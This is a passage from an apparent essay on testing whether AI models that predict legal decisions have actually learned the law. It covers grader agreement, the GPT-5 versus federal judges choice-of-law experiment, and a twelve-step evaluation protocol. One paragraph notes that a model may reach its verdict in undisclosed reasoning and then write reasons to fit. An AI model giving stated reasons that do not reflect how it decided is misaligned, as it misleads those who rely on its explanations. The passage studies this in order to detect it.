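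The conclusion is sensible, but a correlation from this sample only weakly supports it. With 60 answers, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. Nearly all the grades were 4 or 5. The students' grades for comprehensiveness were within a point of each other 87 per cent of the time, but their agreement was little better than chance once the researchers allowed for that clustering. Noisy grades in a narrow range would hide a real relationship. The model graders agreed with one another more than the students did but only weakly with the students, which suggests that the models shared a standard different from the students'.

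GPT-5.4 went through the four steps almost every time without being told to. These steps are standard doctrine and appear in many texts, so following them shows only that the model can reproduce the form of such an assessment. In one answer on *Tergek v Türkiye*, about a prison that withheld printouts sent to a prisoner, the model discussed lawfulness at length and wrote that the facts "strongly" supported finding the interference unlawful. For the Court, that finding would have settled the case in the prisoner's favour, but the model moved on to the next step without drawing that conclusion.

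Written reasons may also play little part in producing the verdict because the model may write them after reaching it. GPT-5.4 used between 1,700 and 3,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per case on internal reasoning that OpenAI does not disclose, more than it used on the published assessment. The model may reach a verdict during that reasoning, or lean towards "violation" because most such cases end that way, and then write an assessment to fit. Holmes suspected judges of the same thing. Medvedeva warns that such explanations can be persuasive but legally empty, and that researchers often grade them by how closely their wording matches a reference text, which rewards the right vocabulary.

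An evaluator can check whether a stated reason matters by combining this test with the previous ones. If a model's output states that a claim fails because the tenant filed on day 97, the evaluator changes the date to day 80 and runs the model again. If the model still predicts failure, but now gives a different reason that was already present in the original facts, the date did not produce the first answer.

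### When the model follows the law and the judges do not

All these tests look for models that predict well without having learned the law, but a model can also know the law and predict poorly. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. A passenger is badly injured in a car accident, and her damages for pain and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas law, as the materials described it, caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The only question is which state's law applies.

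The experimenters made eight versions of the case by varying three things. The court sat in either Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident, or South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took the latter to mean the state where both parties lived. The accident happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Either the injured passenger or the driver was the more sympathetic character. For example, the same person might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another. The judges and the model read the same briefs and authorities. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times with GPT-5.

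GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. Kansas's cap on damages seems to have influenced the judges. Only 31 per cent of them applied Kansas law, though it was the correct choice for 46 per cent, and Posner and Saran suggest that many thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation.

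Following the law can make a model worse at predicting decisions. GPT-5's answers would have predicted the 61 judges' rulings correctly 52 per cent of the time. Always predicting "no cap", regardless of where the accident happened or what the law required, would have been right 69 per cent of the time. A developer choosing by predictive accuracy would therefore have rejected GPT-5, which applied the rule in every version, in favour of a model that did not use it. Fine-tuning GPT-5 on the judges' rulings would have raised its accuracy by teaching it to avoid the cap.

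The judges may have departed from the law less often than the 52 per cent figure suggests. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always points to the parties' home state. The standard lists several connections for a court to weigh, and the materials included authority for applying another state's law, so a judge who applied the law of the place of the accident may have been using the discretion that the standard gives. The judges gave the expected answer more often under Wyoming's rule, which is consistent with some of the South Dakota "errors" being legitimate choices. To the extent that they were, a model that learned the judges' reluctance would have learned how they exercise legal discretion. Posner and Saran also raise the realists' point that judges who soften harsh rules may be doing something valuable. Under the Wyoming rule, though, that defence has to rest on justice,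 because the rule leaves no room for discretion.

The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary cases, in which the facts are disputed and nobody gives the judge a short list of authorities. Its 200 runs are also repeated answers from one model to eight versions of a single dispute. But the experiment can help detect a model that uses another rule in place of the legal one. GPT-4.1, an older model that the researchers also tested, gave the expected answer every time in South Dakota and never in Wyoming, so a test with only South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score. It seems to have applied the law of the parties' home state whatever the court's rule was.

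### A protocol for a benefit with six conditions

Suppose an agency pays the benefit that Bench-Capon invented for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. A company offers the agency a model that matched 99 per cent of 2,000 past decisions, half of which granted the benefit. An evaluator could run the following checks in order.

1. Control the input. Use only claims that officials decided after the model's training ended, and give the model the forms as the claimants sent them, without officials' notes or decision letters.
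2. Run the baselines. Always answering "pay" should score about 50 per cent. A program that has only the name of the official shows how much of the score could come from who decides. Remove that name from the model's input and test it again.
3. Check the record. Ask a welfare lawyer to decide 200 of the claims from the statute without seeing what the officials did. Disagreements scattered over all six conditions are probably slips. If most concern one condition, the officials may be following a mistaken manual, and the lawyer's answers should replace theirs as the standard.
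4. List the likely stand-ins before looking at any results. For the age condition, these include using one age for both sexes and relying on the word "retired". For distance, the obvious one is paying everybody within 50 miles and forgetting that out-patients' spouses must live further away.
5. Score separately the claims that fail exactly one condition. If failures follow the pattern in the earlier calculation, there will be about 16 for each condition.
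6. Build matched claims. Take 50 claims that meet every condition and break one condition at a time, which gives 300 new claims. Keep the changes close to the line: a woman of 59, a man of 64, capital of £3,001. For distance, leave the claimant 30 miles away and turn the in-patient into an out-patient. Even 50 correct answers out of 50 on one condition are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 per cent, so a condition that affects many people needs more.
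7. Make irrelevant edits too, such as a new surname, a different hospital or a reworded letter. The same people should write both kinds of edit, so that the style of the editing does not reveal which claims to refuse. Report the two results side by side, because a model that never changes its answer passes this check and one that always changes it passes the previous one.
8. Remove evidence. Delete the contribution record but leave the claimant's statement that she has paid. If the rules require proof, the model should stop recommending payment.
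9. Change the law. Tell the model that Parliament has raised the capital limit to £5,000, and check that the answer changes only for claimants with between £3,000 and £5,000 who meet the other conditions. Then put the same sentence in a claimant's covering letter, where it should change nothing. A model with no means of taking in a new statute cannot attempt the first part, and the agency would have to refit it after every amendment.
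10. Test the reasons. Whenever the model refuses a claim and names one obstacle, correct that fact and ask again. If the claimant meets the other five conditions, the model should now pay.
11. Retrain the model with several random seeds and repeat checks 5 to 10 each time. Do the same for every update.
12. Examine the disagreements. Collect the claims on which the model and the officials still differ, and have the lawyer decide them from the statute without knowing which answer came from which. GPT-5 disagreed with about half the federal judges while giving the answer that the experiment's designers counted as correct, so none of these claims should count against the model until the lawyer has ruled on it.
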